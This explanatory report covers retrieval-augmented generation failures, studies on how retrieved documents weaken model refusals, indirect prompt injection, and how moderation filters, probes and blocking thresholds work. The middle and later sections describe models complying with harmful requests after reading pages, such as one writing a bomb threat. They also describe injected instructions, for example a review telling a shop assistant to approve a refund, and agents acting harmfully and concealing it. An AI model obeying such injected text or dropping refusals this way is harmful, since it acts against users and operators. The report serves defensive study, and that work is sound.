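A search can return a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of someone asking which laboratory contained the room 404 that supposedly gave the "404" web page error its name. A passage that explains broken links and mistyped addresses is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

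Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether contexts were sufficient, and its judgments matched those of human experts on 93% of 115 difficult examples. On three sets of questions, they counted how often models answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined.

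The models declined fewer questions when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Retrieval that finds too little information can also produce more wrong answers than no retrieval. Rashtchian and Juan report that wrong answers from Gemma, a smaller Google model, rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

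The leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, so refusing all such questions would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency rating with the model's self-rated confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions it did answer by up to 10%.

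The problem persists in small models. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 with up to 32 billion parameters and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 questions with insufficient documents. Some also wrongly refused up to 29.7% of the 300 questions whose documents contained the answer. GPT-5's error rate in the table above rises only from 15.5% to 18.1% when documents are missing, so the strongest models have probably improved since 2024.

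Passages that seem relevant but don't contain the answer can also reduce accuracy when the right passage is present. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.1% of questions correctly when the answer was among ordinary search results, and 47.9% when the other passages were especially distracting.

### Outdated documents and what the model already knows

A context can be sufficient and still lead to a wrong answer, because the definition of sufficiency doesn't require the information in it to be true. For example, an outdated returns policy can contain everything needed to answer a customer's question, but the answer may be wrong under the current policy.

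Retrievers are poor at excluding outdated documents. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information, they returned outdated passages more than half the time. The retrievers best at finding relevant text also returned more old text, presumably because an old policy and its replacement use nearly the same words.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how an outdated document affects a model's answers. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had reversed, such as guidance on the routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks. They first asked each model the questions without documents and kept only those it answered correctly. They then added one genuine but outdated document and asked again.

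Without an instruction to trust the document, 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's became wrong, on just over 50 questions for each model. When the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Developers often write such instructions to stop a model from relying on its memory. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was also vulnerable. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. All the documents had once been correct, and no attacker had planted them.

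These results seem to contradict Do and colleagues, who found that models with the right answer in memory mostly kept to it when the search failed. The documents probably explain the difference. A failed search often returns text about something else, which a model can disregard, whereas the outdated documents gave a clear and official answer to the question.

For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the question's stated date, so that the guidance was either still valid or already superseded. This had little effect on the answers. But when the prompt gave the date when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-70B switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did.

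A shop could therefore mark its old policy "valid until 31 March" instead of relying on the model to compare publication dates. Ranking newer documents higher also helped, but it reduced the share of overturned answers by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points and could backfire if the recorded dates were wrong.

### Documents that contradict each other

If the old policy and its replacement both reach the context, the model has to choose between them. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that checks for contradictions before answering. On ConflictQA, a set of questions with naturally conflicting evidence, ordinary RAG answered 49.2% correctly, and the new system beat its competitors by 5.8 points. Part of that lead came from the judge, a language model that apparently scored the system's answers higher because they were annotated. After a correction for this, the gains across three benchmarks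 were 3.1 to 3.7 points. Self-RAG, which filters the passages first, did slightly worse than ordinary RAG, probably because it removed evidence that the answer needed.

Another approach keeps the documents separate at first. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* tested a method in which several copies of a model discuss the documents over several rounds before another step combines their conclusions. On questions where a name could refer to several people or things, this method scored 11.5 points higher with GPT-4o-mini than putting all the documents in a single context. Two documents that give different answers to such a question may both be right, and a good answer should mention both.

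When one source is less reliable than another, the model may need more information about it. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) paired claims with contradictory reports from sources of varying credibility. The models often relied too heavily on the less credible sources, and performed significantly better when the prompt included background information about each outlet.

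### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, or because a real page doesn't support the claim. Software can detect most missing pages by opening the links, but checking support requires reading the page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two benchmarks, of 100 research tasks each, that measured support. On one, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On the other, which used tasks from real Perplexity searches, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The benchmarks use different scoring rules, so comparing their results is a poor way to measure progress.

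An answer can also be correct while its citation is misleading. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) used questions about scientific papers to compare GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a system that checks and corrects its citations. The two models got higher official scores for their answers, but scored poorly on whether the supplied passages supported their claims. They appeared to answer mostly from what they had learned in training. The checking system scored 0.758 out of 1 for citation accuracy, and declined to answer when the passages didn't contain the answer.

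### Fixed searches and agents that search for themselves

In the basic design, the software searches once and passes on whatever it finds. This fails when the system needs the result of one search to know what to search for next. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give the example of asking which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer. The system must first find out that these were the finales of *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers*, and then search for their lengths.

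In agentic RAG, a language model decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again if necessary. Google's version has a component that compares the retrieved text with the question, lists what is missing and has the system search for it. In Google's own test, the system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly, even though it first had to choose the right one of four document collections. Google reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard RAG.

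An agent does better than a fixed retrieval system at some steps but not others. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a fixed sequence of routing, query rewriting, search and reranking. The agent was better at rewriting queries, with an average ranking score of 55.6 against 52.8. But the fixed system's reranker improved results more than the agent's repeated searches did. The fixed system scored 49.5 and the agent 43.9, slightly below a plain search. The agent searched again in only about 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before.

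*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard search with agents that used the same embedding models, on business documents and on problems that require reasoning. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent's ranking score was 8.7 points higher on average than the standard search's. The agent also roughly halved the performance gap between good and poor embedding models, because it could rephrase queries that failed. Stronger models search more persistently. On the business documents, Opus made 9.2 searches per query, while the weaker gpt-oss-120b made 2.4.

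*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that deeper searches consistently lowered the factual accuracy of long research reports written by agents, while superficial measures of citation quality stayed the same. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to information overload.

Agents are also much slower and more expensive. In tests by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, a standard search took 0.67 seconds, while an agent took 107 seconds and read about 764,000 tokens per query. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) notes that studies of agentic search often let agents use tools generously, while real products have to limit searches and tokens. For a question about a pair of boots, one search and a good reranker are probably enough.

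## Can retrieval make a safe model less safe?

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and similar harms. Adding documents to the context can change which requests a model refuses, as well as how accurately it answers. A system with retrieval may therefore be unsafe even if the model alone refuses almost all harmful requests and the document collection contains nothing dangerous. Retrieval might make the system safer if the model keeps to harmless documents, because it would then have nothing harmful to repeat.

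Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this reasoning. They found that retrieval often makes models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes even when the retrieved documents are harmless. The effect varies a lot between models, and some hardly change.

### Harmless documents, harmful answers

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They used a keyword retriever to choose the paragraphs and instructed the models to answer only from them. Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, graded the answers.

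With retrieval, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval. The results were nearly the same when the prompt let the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information that could lead to unsafe answers, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets included a paragraph that both of the study's graders considered unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in each case.

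| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Unsafe documents made a harmful answer much more likely, although part of that difference comes from the questions, since most of the unsafe sets were about malware. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 7.9% of the time with safe documents and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, so the overall rate was about 9.2%. Answers given with safe documents account for 7.5 points of that total, so removing every dangerous page from the collection would not have prevented most of the harmful answers.

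Gemma-7B was bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. It presumably failed to answer many harmful questions for the same reason, which would explain why it looks like an exception.

An and colleagues read a sample of the harmful answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it used an article on the reasons for climate change denial, and how to counter it, to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added harmful details from its training, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents.

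Retrieval did make one kind of attack harder. An and colleagues used software to find prompts that got past Llama-3-8B's refusals without retrieval, and most of these prompts failed once the system added documents. A safety test of the model alone can therefore overstate or understate how safe the model is with retrieval.

### Agents with access to Wikipedia and the web

The models in that study received documents with every question. An agent can decide whether to search, so it has a chance to refuse first. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with and without access to Wikipedia or the open web. Four were small open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

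The next table gives the study's results on SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks such as spreading misinformation. An automated grader scored safety from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. Each cell gives three results: without retrieval, with Wikipedia, and with one of the study's two web agents.

| Model | Refusals (%) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 / 62 / 67 | 4.82 / 3.78 / 3.75 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 82 / 65 / 62 | 4.71 / 4.29 / 4.18 |
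| Gemma3-4B | 88 / 63 / 61 | 4.44 / 4.01 / 3.79 |
| Mistral0.3-7B | 86 / 57 / 57 | 4.16 / 3.62 / 3.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 / 68 / 57 | 4.59 / 4.10 / 4.06 |

Every refusal rate fell, although GPT-4o-mini's drop with Wikipedia was within the margin of error. Retrieval also improved answers to ordinary questions. LLaMA's average accuracy score on questions about Wikipedia articles rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. Web access did not significantly change LLaMA's safety score on 250 harmless prompts.

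Bias scores also fell with web access. On one test, where a lower score means more stereotyping, Gemma dropped from 4.83 to 2.88 and GPT-4o-mini from 4.28 to 3.37. This result is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues had simplified the test's questions so that an agent could look them up, for example by asking whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. An agent could lose marks for accurately reporting employment statistics.

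The study also included "uncensored" versions of the four open models, altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Yu and colleagues write that agents built on the normal models often behave less safely than these uncensored versions do without retrieval. Their tables support this mainly for bias. On the two tests of harmful requests, only Mistral's two web agents and a LLaMA agent that used vector search scored lower on safety than the uncensored version, all on SafeArena and by less than 0.1 points. The LLaMA agent also refused fewer requests than the uncensored version on both tests.

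To try to solve the problem, Yu and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. On SafeArena, this raised the refusal rate of Gemma's web agent from 61% to 79%, still below its 88% without retrieval. LLaMA's rose from 62% to 79%, close to its 82% without retrieval, while Mistral's stayed about the same.

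Being able to skip the search seems to help somewhat. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that search agents produced harmful answers more often than the models they were built on, but plain RAG was usually even worse because it adds documents to every request. The safest model in that comparison went from 1.9% harmful answers to 11.2% as a search agent.

### Pages that warn against the request

Harmless pages can still contain facts that someone could misuse, so a stricter test would use pages that argue against what the user wants. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests. They sorted the pages into five levels, from warnings and counterarguments to pages that supplied the requested content. GPT-4o graded the answers of eight open models from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

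The average harm score was 1.80 without a retrieved page, 2.91 with pages that supplied the requested material, and 2.25 even with pages that opposed the request. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat. After it read a fire-safety page on how to respond to such threats, it wrote one and added a note that bomb threats are illegal.

Warning pages raised the score for seven of the eight models, but the increase was statistically clear for only five. It was largest for Qwen2.5-14B (0.97 points) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.93), while Gemma-3-12B's score fell slightly. Different levels required different pages, so the pages' length or wording may explain some of the gap between levels.

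The score rose only when the page was about the right subject. When Nawal and colleagues substituted pages on unrelated topics and kept the rest of the set-up the same, the average score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. A long context, the act of calling a tool and the instruction to answer from the page therefore can't explain the increase, since all three were also present with the unrelated pages.

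Nawal and colleagues tested what in a warning page weakens refusals. They rewrote some pages, replacing terms specific to the harmful subject with neutral ones and keeping the warnings. They then measured the probability that two Qwen models would begin their answers with typical refusal words, such as "Sorry".

| Context | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Warning page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
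| Same page without the subject's terms | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The vocabulary of the subject evidently caused most of the increase in harm. The exact figures deserve some caution because the list of refusal words includes "I", which can also begin a helpful answer. The paper also reports testing 50 requests per model for which a warning page had increased harm, but elsewhere it counts only 26 and 28 such requests in the samples it drew from.

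### When the documents contain the answer

A fourth study compares documents that contain the harmful answer with documents that are only about the same subject. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They asked each model every question four times: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with related articles that lacked it, and with random articles on subjects such as birds and gardens. They supplied the articles directly, so retriever mistakes did not affect the comparison.

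The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the specific harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

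All five models revealed far more when the text they were given contained the answer. Related articles had much less effect. Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each reply was harmful. By that measure, related articles left the rates of harmful replies from Gemma, Llama and Ministral at or below their original levels, raised Phi's slightly and raised Qwen's clearly.

This seems to conflict with An and colleagues, who found a large increase for a similar Llama model with safe documents. The choice of requests probably explains some of the difference. *RAG-Safety-Bench* asks for particular facts and excludes requests to write harmful material. If the prompt says to use only the articles and the fact isn't in them, the model has an easy reason not to answer. Writing a bomb threat or a misleading speech doesn't require a particular fact, so a page on the subject can be enough.

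Random articles gave the safest results, partly because many models replied that the documents didn't contain the information, without mentioning that the request was dangerous. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that evaluators should count these replies separately from safety refusals, because the same model might answer once the retriever finds a more relevant document.

Their comparison of graders also gives reason for caution about the other studies, which rely heavily on automated grading. Agreement between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For questions about fraud, one classifier flagged 0.2% of replies and another flagged 16.2%. The overall pattern across the four conditions was similar whichever classifier they used, so comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than its exact percentages.

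### Why refusals weaken

Harmful documents clearly contribute to the loss of safety. Unrelated documents had little effect or made the models safer, so the length of the context alone doesn't explain it. Yu and colleagues concluded that the loss is largely independent of the retrieved text, because one document was enough to cause it and better searches didn't make it worse. But they varied the amount and accuracy of the retrieved text and never tried pages on unrelated subjects, so their experiment couldn't detect the effect of relevance.

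The best-supported explanation for harmful answers from harmless pages is that a page on the subject prompts the model to use what it already knows. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful answers contained details missing from the warning pages, and that their wording was closer to what the model wrote when its tendency to refuse was removed. This evidence comes from two Qwen models and may apply less well to other models, because Qwen was also the family in which related documents did the most harm in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

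Another possibility is that documents change the task, as both An and colleagues and Yu and colleagues suggest. Most safety training uses requests without documents, and the model may treat a request to answer from five paragraphs as a reading exercise. If so, developers should include retrieved documents in safety training. *SafeSearch* supports this idea indirectly, because training agents only to give better answers substantially increased their harmful answers.

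The order of the harmful request and the retrieval also matters. In the main experiment by Nawal and colleagues, the user sent a link and the harmful request in one message, so the model had already begun to act on the request when it fetched the page. When the user first asked only for the page and made the harmful request in the next message, the average harm score fell from 2.66 to 2.44, with a decrease in seven of eight models. The extra message, which gave the model another chance to refuse, seems to explain only part of this drop, because opening with a greeting instead of the page request lowered the score by only about a third as much.

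Separating the steps also improved accuracy on ordinary trivia questions, from 68.5% to 85.0%. However, it removes only about a quarter of the score increase seen when a page is included. It is easier to use with a pasted link than with a search, because search software can't choose a page until it knows the question.

### Evidence on leading models

None of the four studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The strongest models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and their results differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers barely changed when it was given safe documents, while GPT-4o's roughly tripled.

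Nawal and colleagues tried warning pages on six closed models. Harm scores rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. These figures exclude copyright requests, for which the pages made four of the six models much safer. Fetching the page in a separate step reduced harm for five of the models tested but raised DeepSeek-V3's rate of harmful answers from 23.1% to 32.7%.

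Retrieval seems to reduce refusals less in larger models. Yu and colleagues gave four sizes of Gemma access to Wikipedia. On the SafeArena benchmark, the smallest model's refusal rate fell from 82% to 24%, and the largest model's fell from 91% to 70%. In another test, OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent that used a web browser, refused 79% of the harmful prompts, compared with 97% for the baseline model without tools. Operator could do much more than retrieve text, so retrieval may not be the only cause of that difference.

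Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their questions would break the providers' terms of service, and they didn't want to be banned. They suggest that researchers with internal access run the benchmark and publish the results.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than through direct access with no system prompt. Anthropic found that such instructions also helped Claude Mythos 5.1. These comparisons measure the effect of instructions, and a model that does well on them could still become less safe when it reads documents. The results for larger and better-defended models suggest that retrieval now reduces safety less at the frontier, but this is an extrapolation.

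### Planted falsehoods and instructions

Nobody had tampered with the documents in these four studies. In practice, someone who can edit a web page or add a file to a company's collection can plant text for the model to find.

The simplest way retrieval can make a model less safe is by giving it a false claim. Ahmed and colleagues found that genuine but outdated documents overturned many correct answers, and a convincing forgery would probably do the same. A shop can limit who edits its returns policy, but the operator of a system that searches the open web can't control who writes the pages it retrieves.

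An attacker can also put instructions in text that the model will retrieve, which is called indirect prompt injection. The user's request, the system prompt and the retrieved page all reach the model as text, so the model may follow a command in the page as if the user had given it. For example, a product review might contain an instruction for a shop's AI assistant to approve a refund. The danger grows as the model is given more tools, because it can then take harmful actions as well as write a bad answer.

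*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks on agents, classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised on average. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku completed only 52.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% normally, so an attack can disrupt the work without taking control of the agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and conceal it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The model's family and training methods mattered more than its general ability, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer to connect to the web.

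Defences around the model can greatly reduce the risk. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios.

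Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of real situations, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of them (3 ÷ 129, a standard approximation for a 95% upper limit). Real attackers can also keep trying and adapt to the defences. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

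## How do moderation filters decide what to block, and what do they get wrong?

Both retrieved documents and attackers can weaken a model's refusals. Anthropic generated 10,000 prompts meant to get past the safety training of a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86% of them succeeded when the model had no other protection. Developers therefore add moderation filters. A filter's mistakes depend on what it checks, what examples it was trained on and how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it.

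### What a filter reads

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. It can stop a harmful request before the model has called any tools, but it has to predict the answer's content from the request. An output classifier reads the answer, so it can check for harmful content directly. But if it sees only the answer, it may fail to flag a list of quantities that would look alarming next to the question. An exchange classifier avoids this problem by reading the request and the answer together.

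Most chat products display text while the model is still writing. A filter that waits for the complete answer makes the user wait too, so some systems use a streaming classifier, which scores the text again every few words and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high. Developers have to choose between stopping the answer early, based on little evidence, and stopping it later, when some harmful text is already on the screen and the user may have read it.

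A probe reads the model's internal activity. As a neural network processes text, it calculates long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns them into a single score:

*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length, which the probe learned from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, as a retriever does when it compares two vectors, then adds a constant *b*. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model calculates its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. But it needs access to the inside of the model. The shop from the earlier example rents its model over the internet, so it couldn't add a probe, though the model's developer could.

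Filters often check more than the user's message. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and connected tools. A file elsewhere in a project can therefore trigger the filter even when the programmer's question is harmless.

### Cheap checks first

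Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Anthropic found that its first prototype of "constitutional classifiers", filters trained from written rules, was compute-intensive and refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later design, a cascade in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one.

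Suppose the probe uses 1 unit of compute per request, the strong classifier uses 100, and the probe forwards 5% of requests to the strong classifier. For every 100 requests, the probe uses 100 units and the strong classifier uses 5 × 100 = 500, a total of 600. Running the strong classifier on all 100 would use 10,000.

Anthropic's design, which also combines probes with external classifiers, used 40 times less computation than its baseline exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the filter adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, but some attacks may still have produced answers to some of the questions.

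The first check in a cascade can have a very low threshold for flagging requests, because a false alarm only uses some extra computation. It also limits what the whole system can catch, since a harmful request that it misses never reaches the stronger classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

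### Turning written rules into a classifier

Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and developers rarely have enough real ones near the boundary between harmless and harmful. For a constitutional classifier, developers first write a list of what to allow and what to block. This list is called a "constitution", but it is separate from the one that describes how Claude should behave. For each rule, a language model generates example exchanges to allow and others to block, and the developers train the classifier on them. When the policy changes, they can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter without changing the main model.

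For its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic started with harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the attacks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts through tools, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

Anthropic trained Fable 5's filter to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity work. The table follows Anthropic's published policy for that model. In it, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses.

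| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
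| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, studying for certificates | Allow |

"Dual use" means the same work can help an attacker or a defender. These categories exclude cheating in video games and fraud that involves no hacking, although other filters may cover some of these subjects.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier usually produces a score, and the system blocks a request when its score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks a request that scores 0.6 and allows one that scores 0.4.

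A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both at once requires a better classifier.

Most of a filter's flags can be wrong even when its error rates are low, because harmful requests are rare. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags will be wrong.

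| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 |

The filter flags 10,940 requests, of which 950 are harmful, so only about 9% of its flags are right. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), *r* the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is:

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

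Even if the filter caught every harmful request, the share of blocked requests that are harmful would still be about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

A filter that is usually wrong when it blocks can still be worth having if a missed harmful request is much worse than a blocked harmless one. Let *B* be the harm from blocking a harmless request, *H* the harm from allowing a harmful one, and *p* the probability that a request is harmful. Blocking does less expected harm than allowing when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, so the best threshold for *p* is *B* / (*B* + *H*).

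If a wrongly blocked message costs a shop $10 in lost business and a successful refund trick costs it $990, the threshold for blocking should be 10 / (10 + 990) = 0.01. The shop should then block even messages that are almost 99% likely to be harmless. This calculation works only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, which developers have to check.

### An experiment with 970 prompts

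Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured how a filter changes the behaviour of a complete, though very small, system. They used Jev, a model that answers a developer's question with a probability, to protect Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They tested the system on 720 harmful prompts, 520 from the AdvBench collection and 200 from XSTest, and on 250 safe prompts from XSTest. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo.

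The study compared three set-ups. In the first, the model had no filter. In the second, a filter called Jev scored each prompt and blocked any that scored 0.5 or more. The third, tiered set-up blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and allowed those that scored below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, and Jev scored the answer without seeing the prompt.

| Set-up | AdvBench prompts answered (of 520) | Harmful XSTest prompts answered (of 200) | All harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
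|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 349 | 178 | 527 | 3 |
| Input filter | 2 | 15 | 17 | 27 |
| Tiered review | 3 | 37 | 40 | 10 |

The input filter stopped nearly all answers to harmful prompts but also refused about one in nine safe prompts. Tiered review refused far fewer safe prompts but answered more than twice as many harmful ones. The input filter blocked the question "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59. Under tiered review, the user received the model's answer because it scored only 0.03. Both set-ups blocked the judo question.

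Most of this difference came from the higher threshold, and reviewing the answers contributed little. Without the review, the tiered set-up would have answered 47 harmful prompts and refused 4 safe ones. The review stopped 7 answers to harmful prompts and 6 to safe ones.

A single input filter with its threshold raised to 0.765 outperformed the original tiered set-up. Both refused 10 safe prompts, but the system answered 33 harmful prompts with the single filter and 40 with the tiered set-up. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tuned the tiered set-up's thresholds, the system answered 27 harmful prompts and again refused 10 safe ones.

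But they had chosen these thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing. In a fairer check, they tuned both set-ups on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The two then performed identically, and the tuned tiered set-up sent no answers to review. Both refused 14% of the safe prompts in the test set, although the tuning had limited such refusals to 10%. A developer who sets a threshold on a small sample should expect similar gaps between tuning and test results.

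The choice of test prompts also affects how good a filter looks. Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98 and the harmful XSTest prompts 0.87. The two filtered set-ups gave 2 and 3 answers on AdvBench, but 15 and 37 on XSTest, so a developer who tested only on AdvBench would have seen almost no difference in safety between them.

"Answered" means only that the user received something other than a refusal. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and judged 6 safe. The keyword search used to detect refusals also made mistakes, such as counting a harmless answer about whether pineapples can join political parties as a refusal.

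The experiment's prompts were also very different from real traffic, since 74% of them were harmful. The input filter blocked 722 prompts, and 698 of those blocks (97%) were right. With the same error rates on the million requests in the earlier example, it would flag about 969 harmful requests and 96,000 harmless ones, so only 1% of its flags would be right. The real figure would probably be much better, because most people's questions sound less alarming than XSTest's, but a filter's accuracy on a benchmark is still a poor guide to how often its flags are right in a product.

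### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic set a threshold for Claude Fable 5's filters and then changed it publicly, and the case is unusually well documented. The company released the model on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer filters and was available only to selected organisations.

Fable 5's new filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter flagged a request, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

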